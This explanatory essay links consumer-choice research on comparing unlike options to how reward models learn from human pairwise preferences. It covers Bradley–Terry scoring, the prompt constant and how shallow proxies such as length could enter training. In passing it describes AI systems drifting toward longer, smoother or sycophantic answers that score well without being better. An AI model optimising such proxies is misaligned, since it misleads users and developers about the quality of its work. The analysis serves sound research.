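# How People Compare Dissimilar Options, and What It Means for AI Trained on Preferences

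## What is being compared, and how a reward model learns from comparisons

People often have to choose between options that have little in common. How they do this matters for AI systems, which are trained partly on human choices between pairs of answers. Suppose someone has to decide which of two answers from an AI assistant is better. One is a corrected program for a user whose own version kept crashing, and the other is a letter of condolence for a user whose colleague has lost a parent.

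A programmer would judge the program by whether it runs, whether it handles an empty input file and how fast it finishes. None of these criteria apply to the condolence letter, which a reader would judge by its tact, its sincerity and perhaps whether it shares a memory of the dead person. Someone who has to choose between them needs a standard that fits both. It could be a demanding one, such as how well each answer serves the person who asked for it, or one that can be judged at a glance, such as which answer is longer or reads more smoothly. If judges tend to settle for length and smoothness, an AI system trained on their choices may learn to write longer, smoother answers that are no better.

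The vocabulary for such cases comes from consumer research. Johnson (1984), in *Consumer Choice Strategies for Comparing Noncomparable Alternatives*, started from attributes, the properties used to describe an option, such as a television's screen size or a refrigerator's freezer space. By extension, accuracy is an attribute of an answer. Comparability is the degree to which the same attributes describe both options. Two televisions share nearly all their attributes, a television and a stereo share some, and a television and a Hawaiian holiday share little besides having a price.

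For AI systems, the options are answers to prompts, the instructions that users type. In a same-prompt comparison, a judge chooses between two answers to one prompt, such as two corrections of the same program. In a cross-prompt comparison, the answers respond to different prompts. Their comparability can still be high, as with two condolence letters to different families. A cross-task comparison is a cross-prompt comparison between different kinds of work, such as a corrected program and a condolence letter, and it leaves the judge with the fewest shared attributes to compare.

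### From choices to scores

A reward model gives an answer a numerical score, and developers build it from human choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers that people have written. Such answers are expensive, and no single answer is correct for qualities like tone or politeness, so developers next give people the easier task of picking the better of two answers. The reward model learns to predict those picks. Finally, developers train the language model again to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

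Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number, the score. The earlier layers turn the prompt and the answer into a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a language model from Meta). In the simplest design, the score is a weighted sum of those numbers.

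The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams. If answer A has the score rA and answer B the score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose one correction of the crashing program scores 2 and another scores 1. For this difference of 1, the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a judge picks the higher-scoring correction. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. During training, each pair adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the judge picked the higher-scoring correction and 1.31 if the judge picked the other. The algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total penalty. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models, this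 amounts to training a classifier to predict which answer people chose. The judges never supply scores, so training looks for the scores that make their choices most probable.

It is hard to tell from a choice why someone made it. Liu, Shi and Sun take an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's judgments on AI answers. A user asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that the user should check the latest sources. The judge preferred the Ramaphosa answer, which was more accurate, but also longer, more cautious and more polite, and any of these qualities could explain the choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) treats this as a basic weakness of Bradley–Terry training, because the label doesn't record which quality decided the choice, so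 the reward model has to rely on patterns across many similar pairs.

The finished reward model is used in place of the judges. The AI system writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm also applies a penalty that grows as the system drifts from its earlier behavior. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes one method, group relative policy optimization, in which the system writes a group of answers to the same question. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Three answers with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 get values of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and training makes the top one more likely and the bottom one less likely. Developers can also leave the system unchanged and use best-of-N sampling, in which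 it generates N answers and they keep the one that the reward model scores highest.

### The prompt constant

If we add 5 to the scores of both program corrections, they become 7 and 6, the difference is still 1, and the probability is still 0.73. The prompt constant is an amount, like this 5, that can be added to the score of every answer to one prompt without changing their order. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, contains a proof that such a shift leaves every same-prompt probability unchanged. More same-prompt comparisons cannot help determine the constant, because it is in both answers' scores and subtracting one from the other removes it.

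Comparing answers to the same prompt doesn't establish how scores should compare across prompts. Suppose the letter of condolence scores 1.5 and the better program scores 2. The formula gives the program a 0.62 chance of winning. If every answer to the letter prompt scored 5 points higher, the program's chance would fall to 0.01, but the reward model would fit any number of same-prompt comparisons equally well. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also notes that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong.

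This does no harm in ordinary training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) includes a proof that two reward functions lead to the same optimal system if they differ only by a constant for each prompt. In the group method above, for example, subtracting the mean cancels the constant. The constant doesn't affect best-of-N sampling either. It matters when developers pool answers to many prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones, as they do when filtering training data.

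In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much a reward model's raw scores reveal about which prompts have better answers. They took 378 prompts with four answers each, all rated by humans for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and had six published reward models select the top 30 percent of the whole pool. They then subtracted from each score the model's average score for other answers to the same prompt, which preserves the ranking within each prompt. When they repeated the selection with these adjusted scores, the average human rating of the selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The raw scores therefore did carry information about which prompts had good answers, even in the three models trained on pairwise choices, whose training objective does not require it. That information is not dependable, though. On a later set of ratings, differences between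 prompts accounted for 34 to 64 percent of the variation in the six models' scores, while the human ratings barely varied between prompts.

A cross-prompt comparison puts scores from different prompts on a common scale. If judges picked the program over the letter about 62 times in 100, training would heavily penalize and correct the version of the reward model that gives the program a 1 percent chance. Ratings of single answers can also put scores on a common scale. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models to match each prompt's average rating, the answers selected from the pool were rated 0.12 points higher than with otherwise identical training that ignored the averages. However, accuracy within prompts fell from 76.1 to 75.3 percent.

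Another advantage of cross-prompt comparisons is that they don't need a second answer to any prompt. A log of 10,000 conversations with one answer each contains no same-prompt pairs but nearly 50 million cross-prompt pairs. The Bradley–Terry formula can be applied to these pairs too. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) finds no theoretical reason to compare only answers to the same prompt, and argues that mixing prompts would improve the labels. All of this assumes that people judge unlike answers by quality. If they judge by length, the comparison still fixes the constant, but at a value that reflects length.

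### How developers collect comparisons now

Same-prompt comparison remains the usual practice. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, reports that almost everyone trains on pairwise choices, reduced to a chosen and a rejected answer, and counts NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets among the best open examples. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition, which has 40,476 samples from more than 6,400 annotators. Two different models answered each prompt. Three to five people then compared the answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and gave a short reason. The researchers averaged the three scores that agreed most.

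Wang and colleagues also matched annotators to tasks by expertise. Those who judged science answers needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. Such matching would be hard for comparisons across tasks, since few people are expert in both programs and condolence letters. A judge who lacks expertise in one of them has even more reason to rely on qualities that anyone can see.

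Newer collections also compare answers to the same prompt. *RightDiff* (November 2026) still takes some of its roughly 109,000 training pairs from HelpSteer3. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) adds 6,858 comparisons from a public site where users ask two hidden models for the same website and vote for one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), the same model wrote both answers, which differ only in whether it could consult stored information about the user. The study's 87 participants made about 1,000 such judgments. Ten of them repeated 75 judgments three days later and chose the same answer only 68 percent of the time, so human choices are noisy even when the options are about as comparable as they can be.

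### Abstract, generic and shallow

Johnson proposed that people who face unlike options move to more abstract attributes until they find some that the options share. A shopper can compare a stereo with a television on entertainment value, but if a refrigerator is added, the shopper may have to compare them on necessity. An abstract criterion is far removed from concrete properties, while a generic criterion applies to almost any option. Johnson warned in a footnote that abstractness and generality may not always coincide, and price shows that they need not, because it is highly concrete yet applies to everything in a shop.

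A shallow proxy is an easily seen feature that stands in for quality but doesn't always track it. The standard example for AI answers is length, which is generic and concrete, and a long answer can be a bad one. Necessity is also generic, but it isn't a shallow proxy because it is abstract and can't be seen on the surface of a product. Some shallow proxies are not generic. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, annotators should check that code has enough comments, the notes that explain a program to human readers. A judge who only counts the comments is using a shallow proxy that applies to code but not to, say, a letter of condolence.

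| Criterion | Abstract | Generic | Shallow proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | yes | yes | no |
| Length | no | yes | yes |
| Number of comments in a program | no | no | yes |
| Whether a program copes with an empty file | no | no | no |

Evidence that people switch to abstract standards therefore does not by itself show that they judge superficially. A judge who asks whether the program or the letter did more for its user is applying an abstract, generic standard, and may be judging very well.

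### The hypothesis

The worry about cross-task training data is a chain of four links, and it can break at any of them.

1. Unlike options push judges towards generic criteria. This is a criterion shift, a change in the relative weights a judge gives to attributes that comes from the pairing itself. Johnson's experiments with household goods gave the first evidence, for abstract criteria in particular.
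2. When the options are AI answers, those generic criteria include shallow proxies such as length and fluency. Judges might instead hold on to usefulness, and then there would be nothing bad to pass on.
3. The reward model learns the proxies. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives some reason to expect this, since it describes Bradley–Terry models as prone to pick up surface features that go along with the label.
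4. The AI system acts on what the reward model has learned. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the condition for a system that training has brought to its optimum: a feature becomes more common if, among the answers the original system would give to a prompt, it tends to go together with a high reward (strictly, if it has a positive covariance with the exponential of the reward).

The prompt constant matters again in the last link, because the algorithm compares responses to the same prompt. If the reward model learns from cross-task choices only to score letters above programs, it adds the same amount to every letter's score. That amount cancels when the algorithm compares letters with letters, so it doesn't change how the system writes. But if the model learns to score longer responses higher, it will also favor the longer of two letters or two programs, and training will make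 both kinds of response longer.

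## Choosing between household goods of different kinds: Johnson's 1984 experiments

The first step in the argument is that dissimilar options lead people towards criteria that apply to both. The main evidence comes from two experiments that Johnson ran with students at the University of Chicago. Earlier studies of decision-making had almost all used products of one kind, such as two brands of television, which a shopper can compare on screen size and picture quality. Johnson asked how people compare products of different kinds, such as a television and a refrigerator.

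### Two ways to compare unlike goods

Johnson assumed that shoppers want the best product but also want to save effort. With two televisions, the easiest method is usually to compare them one attribute at a time. Seeing which screen is larger takes less work than deciding what a larger screen and a worse picture are worth together. This method fails for a television and a refrigerator because some attributes, such as freezer space, apply to only one of them.

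One way shoppers can choose between a television and a refrigerator is to combine what they know about each into a single judgment of its value, then compare the two judgments. Johnson calls this an across-attribute strategy, because the shopper combines the attributes of one product before looking at the other. It works for any two products, however different. Economists do something similar when they compare guns with butter by their utility.

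Shoppers can also keep comparing products one attribute at a time, which is called a within-attribute strategy, if they find attributes abstract enough to apply to both products. A shopper might judge a television more entertaining than a stereo and the stereo more prestigious. A refrigerator ranks above both on necessity, which is a more abstract attribute.

Abstraction takes two steps. The shopper first has to think of attributes that fit both products, such as safety and handling for a motorcycle and a car, and then give each product a value on each attribute. Someone who knows the products well may remember these values. Others have to work them out from concrete facts, for example by judging how much entertainment a 25-inch color picture provides. Because abstraction is extra work, Johnson expected people to switch gradually to overall evaluations as the products became less alike.

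Alternatively, people might switch straight to overall evaluations whenever two products differ in kind. An overall evaluation is the most abstract kind of judgment, so they would compare a television with a stereo just as abstractly as a television with a car. If people instead became only as abstract as they had to, they would compare the television and the stereo at a middle level of abstraction. To distinguish these two possibilities, the experiments needed pairs of products at three levels of comparability.

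### Experiment 1: thinking aloud about someone else's choice

Johnson constructed the levels by having five people rate how similar 12 durable goods were. Eight of the goods fell into three clear groups: transport (bicycles, motorcycles and cars), home entertainment (televisions, stereos and video recorders) and domestic appliances (washers and refrigerators). Two products of the same kind made a comparable pair. Two products of different kinds from the same group, such as a television and a stereo, made a moderately noncomparable pair, and two from different groups, such as a television and a car, made one of the least comparable pairs.

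Eleven students then thought aloud about 22 short scenarios, one for each pair. In one, Susan has enough birthday money for either a new bicycle or a new stereo. She has already decided which model of each she would buy, and the student had to say how Susan would choose between them. The scenarios were about other people so that students could not just recall one of their own decisions or dismiss one of the products at once. They contained no details of the products.

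Two judges who did not know the hypotheses read the transcripts. They marked every attribute a student mentioned and noted whether the student had compared the two products on it. A remark that the motorcycle is less safe than the car counted as a comparison on safety. Johnson kept only the 717 attributes that both judges had marked. Another 11 marketing students rated how abstract each attribute was, from 0 for very concrete to 10 for very abstract. Three agreed poorly with the rest, so Johnson averaged the ratings of the other eight.

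Comparisons became steadily more abstract as the pairs became less comparable. Excluding price, their mean abstractness was 4.33 for comparable pairs, 5.95 for moderately noncomparable pairs and 7.11 for the least comparable pairs. Students most often compared the moderately noncomparable pairs on use and commuting. For the least comparable pairs, necessity came up in 19 of the 64 comparisons, and importance, the next most common attribute, in only four. Necessity is an abstract attribute rather than an overall evaluation of the product, so its frequent use, like the intermediate mean of 5.95, is evidence against an immediate switch to overall evaluations.

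### Experiment 2: choosing from descriptions

In the second experiment, 12 students chose for themselves between hypothetical products on a screen. Each description gave the product's price and three concrete attributes, with typical values from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products. The students again thought aloud, and a camera tracked their eyes.

Johnson used eye tracking to see how students took in the information. Looking from one product's price to the other's and back suggested a comparison within an attribute, while looking at three attributes of the same stereo in a row suggested across-attribute processing. Johnson counted only looks of at least a quarter of a second, the time people need to recognize what they see, and left out comparisons on price.

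The mean abstractness of the spoken comparisons again rose as the products became less comparable, from 2.25 to 5.88 to 7.25. In eight of the 11 students with usable eye-movement recordings, a significantly larger share of eye-movement sequences went across the attributes of a single product when the pairs were noncomparable. In one student, this share rose from 18 percent for comparable pairs to 50 percent and then 74 percent. However, five of the 11 already spent at least half their sequences on a single product when the pairs were comparable.

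Johnson points out that eye movements cannot establish which strategy a student used. A student might look from a stereo's sound quality to its power while adding up its merits, or while working out how entertaining it would be, to compare it with a television on that one attribute. The evidence from eye movements that students replaced comparisons with overall evaluations is therefore weaker than the evidence from the transcripts that their comparisons became more abstract.

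| | Comparable | Moderately noncomparable | Least comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean abstractness without price, experiment 1 | 4.33 | 5.95 | 7.11 |
| Mean abstractness without price, experiment 2 | 2.25 | 5.88 | 7.25 |
| Price as a share of all comparisons, experiment 1 | 10.4% | 21.3% | 13.5% |
| Price as a share of all comparisons, experiment 2 | 37.8% | 39.0% | 41.5% |
| Comparisons per pair, both experiments | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

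Students also made fewer comparisons as the products became less alike, with the average across both experiments falling from 1.3 per pair to 0.8. In experiment 2, the 12 students made 60 choices between the least comparable products but voiced only 24 comparisons on anything other than price. At least 36 of those choices therefore involved no such comparison and contributed nothing to the mean of 7.25. Some of these students may have used overall evaluations, and others may have decided in a way they didn't voice.

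A questionnaire from Johnson's doctoral research gives some further support for abstraction. Participants read three accounts of how a person might decide and picked the one closest to how they would do it themselves. One described overall evaluation, one described comparison on abstract attributes, and one combined the two. For noncomparable products, participants picked the account based on abstract attributes in 63 percent of cases.

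After the tasks, students rated their knowledge of each product from 0 (complete ignorance) to 20 (the level of an engineer). Neither the average rating for a pair nor the lower of the two was related to how abstract the comparisons were. But few students knew a lot about both products. The lower rating was in the top quarter of the scale for only 8 percent of noncomparable pairs. The result is therefore weak evidence about how an expert in both kinds of option would compare them.

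### Price as the nearest thing to length

Price is the attribute in these experiments most like the length of a text. Both are concrete and apply to options of any kind, and anyone can see which of two prices is higher. If people compare unlike options by whatever concrete attribute they still share, price should make up more of their comparisons as the pairs become less comparable.

In experiment 1, price's share of comparisons rose from 10.4 to 21.3 percent, then fell to 13.5 percent. The peak came mostly from pairs with a large price difference, such as a car and a bicycle, which produced 12 of the 17 price comparisons at the middle level. Among all noncomparable pairs, price accounted for 22.5 percent of comparisons when the price difference was large and 13.3 percent otherwise. Students seem to have brought up price more often when the prices were far apart, whatever else the products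 shared.

For experiment 2, Johnson dropped several of these pairs, including the car with the television and the car with the refrigerator. Price's share of comparisons then rose only from 37.8 to 41.5 percent, and even this increase may reflect remaining price differences. The number of price comparisons fell from 42 for comparable pairs to 17 for the least comparable, but price kept its share because students made fewer comparisons of every kind.

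The move towards abstract criteria, however, still appears when price is included. If price counts as a comparison with an abstractness of 0, the averages for experiment 2 are lower (1.4, 3.6 and 4.2) but still rise. The study therefore supports a move to abstract criteria much better than a move to concrete generic ones.

Seeing prices probably led students to compare goods on price more often. Price made up 14.8 percent of all comparisons in experiment 1, where the scenarios gave no prices, and 38.9 percent in experiment 2, where every description included one. The experiments differed in other ways, so showing prices may not explain the whole increase, but it is much larger than any difference that came from comparability. People comparing AI answers can always see how long they are, so they may rely on length in a similar way.

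Nowlis and Simonson (1997), in *Attribute-task compatibility as a determinant of consumer preference reversals*, proposed that easily compared attributes such as price weigh more when people compare brands directly than when they rate each brand alone. Attributes that are hard to compare but informative on their own, such as the brand name, weigh relatively more in single ratings. If a correction's length behaves like price, it could sway a judge who compares two corrections of the same program, and cross-task comparison would not necessarily make this worse.

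The analogy between price and length is imperfect. A buyer has to pay the price, so it is a good reason to choose one product over another, while a long answer only takes its reader some time. In experiment 2, Johnson also gave higher prices to products with better attributes, so a high price was both a cost and a sign of quality. The percentages measure how often students mentioned price, and a student who mentions it may be leaning towards either the cheaper product or the more expensive one.

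### How far to trust spoken reasons

The two experiments had 23 participants in total, all students at one university, and nobody spent any money. The experiments also used few pairs, but one odd pair is unlikely to have produced the main result. In the statistical analysis, the variation between levels of comparability was about 25 times the variation between pairs in experiment 1, and about 70 times in experiment 2.

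Part of the result was also inevitable. A bicycle and a washer share hardly any concrete attributes except price, so almost any other comparison between them has to be abstract. The informative findings are that people still made such comparisons, and that they used less abstract attributes to compare a television with a stereo than to compare less similar goods.

A bigger problem for the question of shallow proxies is that the evidence consists of reasons people gave aloud. A student who says Susan will buy whatever she needs more may be describing how people choose, or may just be offering a sensible reason. Johnson acknowledges that people may favor strategies that are easy to justify, and experiment 1 in particular asked students to explain a choice on behalf of someone else.

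Suppose a judge prefers a corrected program to a letter of condolence because the program is longer. The judge is unlikely to say so, and may not know it. If the judge says that the program was more useful, the transcript will contain an abstract criterion, although the judge decided by a concrete one, length. Judges' spoken reasons could therefore become more abstract while they rely increasingly on length.

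To detect this, a study has to test which attributes predict people's choices. The students in experiment 2 made choices and rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, but Johnson's analysis covers their reasons and eye movements, so it leaves open how much weight any attribute had. This matters because the first link in the chain is a claim about weights, and the experiments measured which criteria people talked about.

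### Why people avoid overall evaluations

Johnson was not sure why people kept comparing attribute by attribute when they could have compared overall evaluations. Comparing attributes may take less effort. It may also be more precise, because "25.5 miles per gallon" is more exact than "economical", and an overall evaluation is vaguer than either. Or people may not think of comparing overall evaluations.

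Another of his explanations is that overall evaluations may not carry over from one kind of product to another. Someone who thinks Budweiser is a good beer and Coke a very good soft drink doesn't necessarily think Coke is better than Budweiser. Similarly, because of the prompt constant, a reward model's scores don't establish whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another.

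Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, make the more radical claim that people have no universal scale of value. They argue that people instead compare options on a "covering value", a standard specific to the situation. They imagine a university choosing between two job candidates. One has an h-index, a measure of how often others cite a researcher's work, of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. The first is the better researcher and the second the better teacher, but no further quantity, such as "academic quality", determines how many h-index points make up for a point of teaching.

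Walasek and Brown cannot prove that no common scale exists, so they argue that its absence would explain some puzzling behavior. For instance, how much people will pay to avoid pain depends strongly on how much money they have available, which would be odd if they could value pain and money on a single scale. Other evidence suggests that a common scale does exist. Some brain regions respond to the value of rewards as different as money and attractive faces, and people make some trade-offs without hesitation, such as accepting a tiny risk of miscarriage to treat a dangerous brain infection. Walasek and Brown reply that simple rules can produce the same brain signals and choices without a common scale.

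If they are right, a question like "Which of these answers is better?" is incomplete when one answer is a program and the other a letter, so judges have to supply their own standard. One judge might consider which user had the more urgent problem and another which answer took more skill, and the reward model would have to fit a single score to both judgments.

### What later studies found

Johnson was already testing a formal model of the effort and error in each strategy, which appeared in 1986. In *Comparability and Hierarchical Processing in Multialternative Choice* (1988), Johnson studied choices among more than two options. In *The Differential Processing of Product Category and Noncomparable Choice Alternatives* (1989), Johnson distinguished choices between particular products, such as this television and that bicycle, from choices between whole categories, such as televisions and bicycles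 in general. The results supported the prediction that people work from the top down with categories and from the bottom up with particular products. AI answers are particular products in this sense, so a judge would probably start with the details of the program and the letter, then look for a common standard.

By 1997, consumer researchers generally accepted the basic finding. In *Consumer Experience and Consideration Sets for Brands and Product Categories*, Johnson and Lehmann state that people judge product categories on more abstract attributes than they use for brands, and compare categories more as wholes. They cite four studies for the claim about abstractness, but Johnson was an author of three, so the citations are weaker evidence of independent agreement than four separate sources would be.

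The fourth, Corfman's (1991) *Comparability and Comparison Levels Used in Choices among Consumer Products*, is a partial challenge. In an interactive survey, people chose among durable goods and indicated their criteria. They tended to use abstract criteria even when they could easily have compared the products on concrete attributes. If people already judge similar options abstractly, dissimilar options cause less of a shift towards abstract criteria.

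Differences between Johnson's own experiments suggest one reason why results might vary. For comparable pairs, mean abstractness was 4.33 when students had no product details and 2.25 when the details were on the screen. For the least comparable pairs, it was nearly the same, at 7.11 and 7.25. How much abstractness rises as options become less similar therefore depends a good deal on how concretely people judge the similar ones, which may depend on the information in front of them. Judges of AI answers have the full text of both, which is closer to the experiment with details on the screen.

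Corfman also found that people had more trouble choosing between more comparable products, which doesn't fit well with the idea that shared attributes make a choice easy. Cho, Khan and Dhar (2013), in *Comparing Apples-to-Apples or Apples-to-Oranges*, offer an explanation. Some of their participants chose between two chess sets and others between a chess set and a cheese platter. Krakovsky (2013), who described the study for Stanford's business school, reports that each had a $50 gift card to spend. When people chose for themselves, the choice between two chess sets was easier, but when they chose a present for an acquaintance, the choice between a chess set and a cheese platter was easier.

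Cho and colleagues argue that people think more abstractly when they consider someone else, and then ask which present that person would enjoy more. This question helps them choose between a chess set and cheese, but not between two chess sets. Someone judging AI answers is in a similar position to someone buying a present, because the answers were written for other people. The judge might naturally ask which answer helped its user more, and that would weaken the second link in the chain. But the study measured how difficult the choices felt, not how well people chose or whether something more superficial influenced them.

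*Effects of Framing on Evaluation of Comparable and Noncomparable Alternatives by Expert and Novice Consumers* (Bettman and Sujan, 1987) tested whether people evaluate products differently depending on which criterion is brought to their attention beforehand. The criterion affected novices' evaluations of both comparable and noncomparable products, but it affected experts' evaluations only when the products were noncomparable. Expertise evidently protects people from outside suggestions only when the options are of the same kind.

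When a criterion was readily available, people's thoughts about unlike products also became more like their thoughts about similar ones. Bettman and Sujan suggest that the basic difference may be that people already have a criterion for comparing similar options but usually have to construct one for unlike options. This would give AI developers some control, because they could use their guidelines to instruct judges to ask which answer served its user better. Without such an instruction, the first criterion that comes to mind could just as well be length.

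## Giving extra weight to what two options share

Johnson's students often had to look for a standard that fitted both products. But when two options already share an attribute, people tend to give it extra weight. This could matter for AI training because any two answers have a length, even when they have little else in common.

### Comparing students on one shared score

The early experiments on this tendency used predictions rather than purchases. Slovic and MacPhillamy (1974), in *Dimensional commensurability and cue utilization in comparative judgment*, showed people pairs of high-school students and asked how far apart their college grade averages would be. Both students had a score on one shared dimension, such as English skills. Each also had a score on a dimension that the other lacked, such as quantitative aptitude for one and the need to achieve success for the other.

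Slovic and MacPhillamy then used regression to estimate how much each score contributed to the predictions. A dimension carried more weight when both students had a score on it than when only one did. This is hard to justify, because a student's English score is just as informative about their future grades whether or not the other student has one.

An invented pair shows how the extra weight can reverse a choice. Suppose that the average on every test is 50.

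| | English skills | Quantitative aptitude | Need to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 60 | 55 | unknown |
| Student B | 50 | unknown | 70 |

A judge who considers all three scores equally informative and assumes the unknown ones are average will put A 15 points above average and B 20 points above, and so predict better grades for B. If the judge counts English double because both students have a score for it, A rises to 25 points and B stays at 20, so the judge predicts better grades for A. The prediction switches to A when English counts more than one and a half times as much as each of the other scores.

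Shifts of this size do occur in related experiments. In *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky asked 77 students to predict the market value of 12 companies from the previous year's market value in dollars and a ranking by profit. The dollar figure had 64 percent of the weight among students who predicted an amount in dollars, but 32 percent among those who predicted a rank. The weight shifted because the information matched the form of the answer, not because two options shared an attribute. In a similar task about history grades, students who predicted numerically favored the candidate with the better letter grade 58 percent of the time when they predicted a grade and 42 percent when they predicted a rank. The difference was smaller when they only had to pick the better of two candidates, at 56 and 49 percent.

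Across five experiments, Slovic and MacPhillamy warned people against giving extra weight to shared scores, told them the correct answers and rewarded them for accuracy, but none of this reduced the extra weight. Kivetz and Simonson (2000), in *The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice*, add that putting all the scores on the same scale made no difference, nor did giving people details of how the scores were distributed. Carelessness and confusion about the scales are therefore unlikely explanations.

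Slovic and MacPhillamy's explanation is that two scores on one dimension are easier to compare than scores on different dimensions. A judge can easily see that 60 is higher than 50, but has to work out what each score is worth to compare an aptitude score of 55 with a need-to-achieve score of 70.

### Choices that run in a circle

Kivetz and Simonson tested whether the same thing happens when people choose products. About 3,000 people took part in their studies, most of them travelers at an airport or visitors to a science museum. In one version, portable computer A had 16 megabytes of memory and 8 hours of battery life, while B had a speed of 166 megahertz and 3 hours of battery life. Battery life was the only attribute listed for both, and it favored A. A third computer, C, shared one attribute with A, on which C was better, and a different one with B, on which C was worse.

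Someone who mainly follows the shared attribute will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. These choices form a cycle, so no ranking of the three computers can fit them. When each person made all three choices, 28 percent of 94 people produced this cycle with computers, 14 percent of 142 with yogurts and 12 percent of 131 with cordless phones. Only two people in the three groups produced the opposite cycle, which would have been just as common if people had been choosing at random. When each person made only one of the three choices between computers, 62 percent chose A over B, 64 percent chose B over C and 79 percent chose C over A.

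A Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce a cycle because it gives each option a single score. If it learned from equal numbers of these three choices, its best fit would give A a 44 percent chance of being chosen over B, B a 46 percent chance over C, and C a 61 percent chance over A. Each figure is 18 percentage points below the share of people who made that choice. The extra weight largely cancels out because each attribute was shared in only one of the three pairs.

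Extra weight on length would not cancel out in this way. Any two answers can be compared on length, so the extra weight would favor the longer answer each time. The choices would not form a cycle, and a single score could fit them easily, so developers who checked their data for contradictory choices would not notice the extra weight.

In one study, 115 people wrote an explanation before each choice. They cited an attribute in 59 percent of cases when both options had it and in 40 percent when only one did. They also interpreted missing information, such as an unknown driving time to a health club, in ways that favored the option with the better shared attribute. When a health club, yogurt or phone was worse on the shared attribute, people held its missing information against it in 20 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent when the same option was better. They explicitly dismissed the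 missing information as unimportant in 12 percent of cases when the option was better on the shared attribute, but in only 1 percent when it was worse.

A person who reasons like this will probably find the choice easy. People who picked the option that was better on the shared attribute rated the difficulty of the choice at 3.4 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 4.1 for those who picked the other option. Of the people who found their choice relatively easy, 68 percent picked the option that was better on the shared attribute, compared with 57 percent of the rest. If people who judge AI answers behave the same way, developers who keep only the confident judgments may increase this bias in their data.

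Kivetz and Simonson also ruled out several other explanations. The cycle was about as strong when they described each product in a sentence instead of listing the values in a table, which matters here because AI answers are prose. Format seems to matter for some related effects, though. In *Attribute commensurability and context effects in preferential choice*, Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood (2024) ran two online experiments with 954 adults on how the format of attribute values directs attention and thereby affects how surrounding options influence a choice. When Kivetz and Simonson replaced the missing values with ones near the middle of the range, the cycle ran the other way, because the option that was worse on the shared attribute was now better on the other two. So people were not just filling the gaps with average values.

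In another version, people studied all three products before learning that one was unavailable. Everyone had the same information, but most still chose the option that was better on whatever attribute the remaining two shared. This comes close to directly demonstrating a criterion shift, because only the pairing differed between the groups, and it changed what people chose, not just what they said about their choices.

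### Why shared attributes stand out

Ease is part of the explanation, but psychologists have also proposed a more general theory, called structural alignment, in which people compare two things by first matching up their parts and then noticing how the matching parts differ. Dogs and cats both make a noise, so barking versus meowing is an alignable difference, meaning a difference on an attribute that both have. Fetching is a nonalignable difference, because dogs do it and nothing about cats corresponds to it.

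Oddly, the theory implies that people should find it easier to name a difference between similar things than between dissimilar ones. *Structural Alignment in Comparison* (Gentner and Markman, 1994) tested this with 32 students, who each saw 40 pairs of words. Half the pairs were similar, such as "hotel" and "motel", and half were dissimilar, such as "magazine" and "kitten". The students had five minutes to write down one difference for as many pairs as they could, starting with the easiest.

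The students named a difference for an average of 11.4 similar pairs but only 5.9 dissimilar ones. Almost the whole gap came from alignable differences, such as a hotel being more expensive than a motel. Students listed 9.0 of these for similar pairs and 3.9 for dissimilar pairs, while nonalignable differences were about equally rare for both, at 2.5 and 2.0. The students might have found the similar pairs more eye-catching, so Gentner and Markman repeated the experiment with 48 students who each saw only one type of pair. Those with similar pairs still named more differences, 18.4 against 13.8.

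*Comparison and choice* (Medin, Goldstone and Markman, 1995) reviewed the parallels between judging similarity and making decisions. If choosing between two options involves aligning them, people should overlook attributes that only one option has, even important ones. In research that included choices between video games, Markman and Medin (1995) had already found that people refer more often to alignable differences (differences on an attribute both options have) than to nonalignable ones (attributes only one option has). *Alignability and Attribute Importance in Choice* (Lindemann and Markman, 1996) then tested whether this still holds when the nonalignable differences are important.

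Lindemann and Markman gave 56 people short descriptions of invented colleges, two at a time, and asked which one a younger brother or sister should apply to. Each pair of descriptions contained two alignable differences, such as better and worse housing, and two attributes that only one description mentioned, such as the quality of teaching. They removed different sentences in different versions, so each statement was part of an alignable difference for some readers and not for others. Another group had rated how important the statements were. Of the 56 people, 32 wrote a justification after choosing and 24 thought aloud while deciding.

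| Average number of attributes mentioned per person | Shared by both colleges | Given for only one |
|---|---|---|
| More important, written justification | 1.72 | 0.91 |
| Less important, written justification | 1.22 | 0.87 |
| More important, thinking aloud | 3.17 | 1.58 |
| Less important, thinking aloud | 2.92 | 2.08 |

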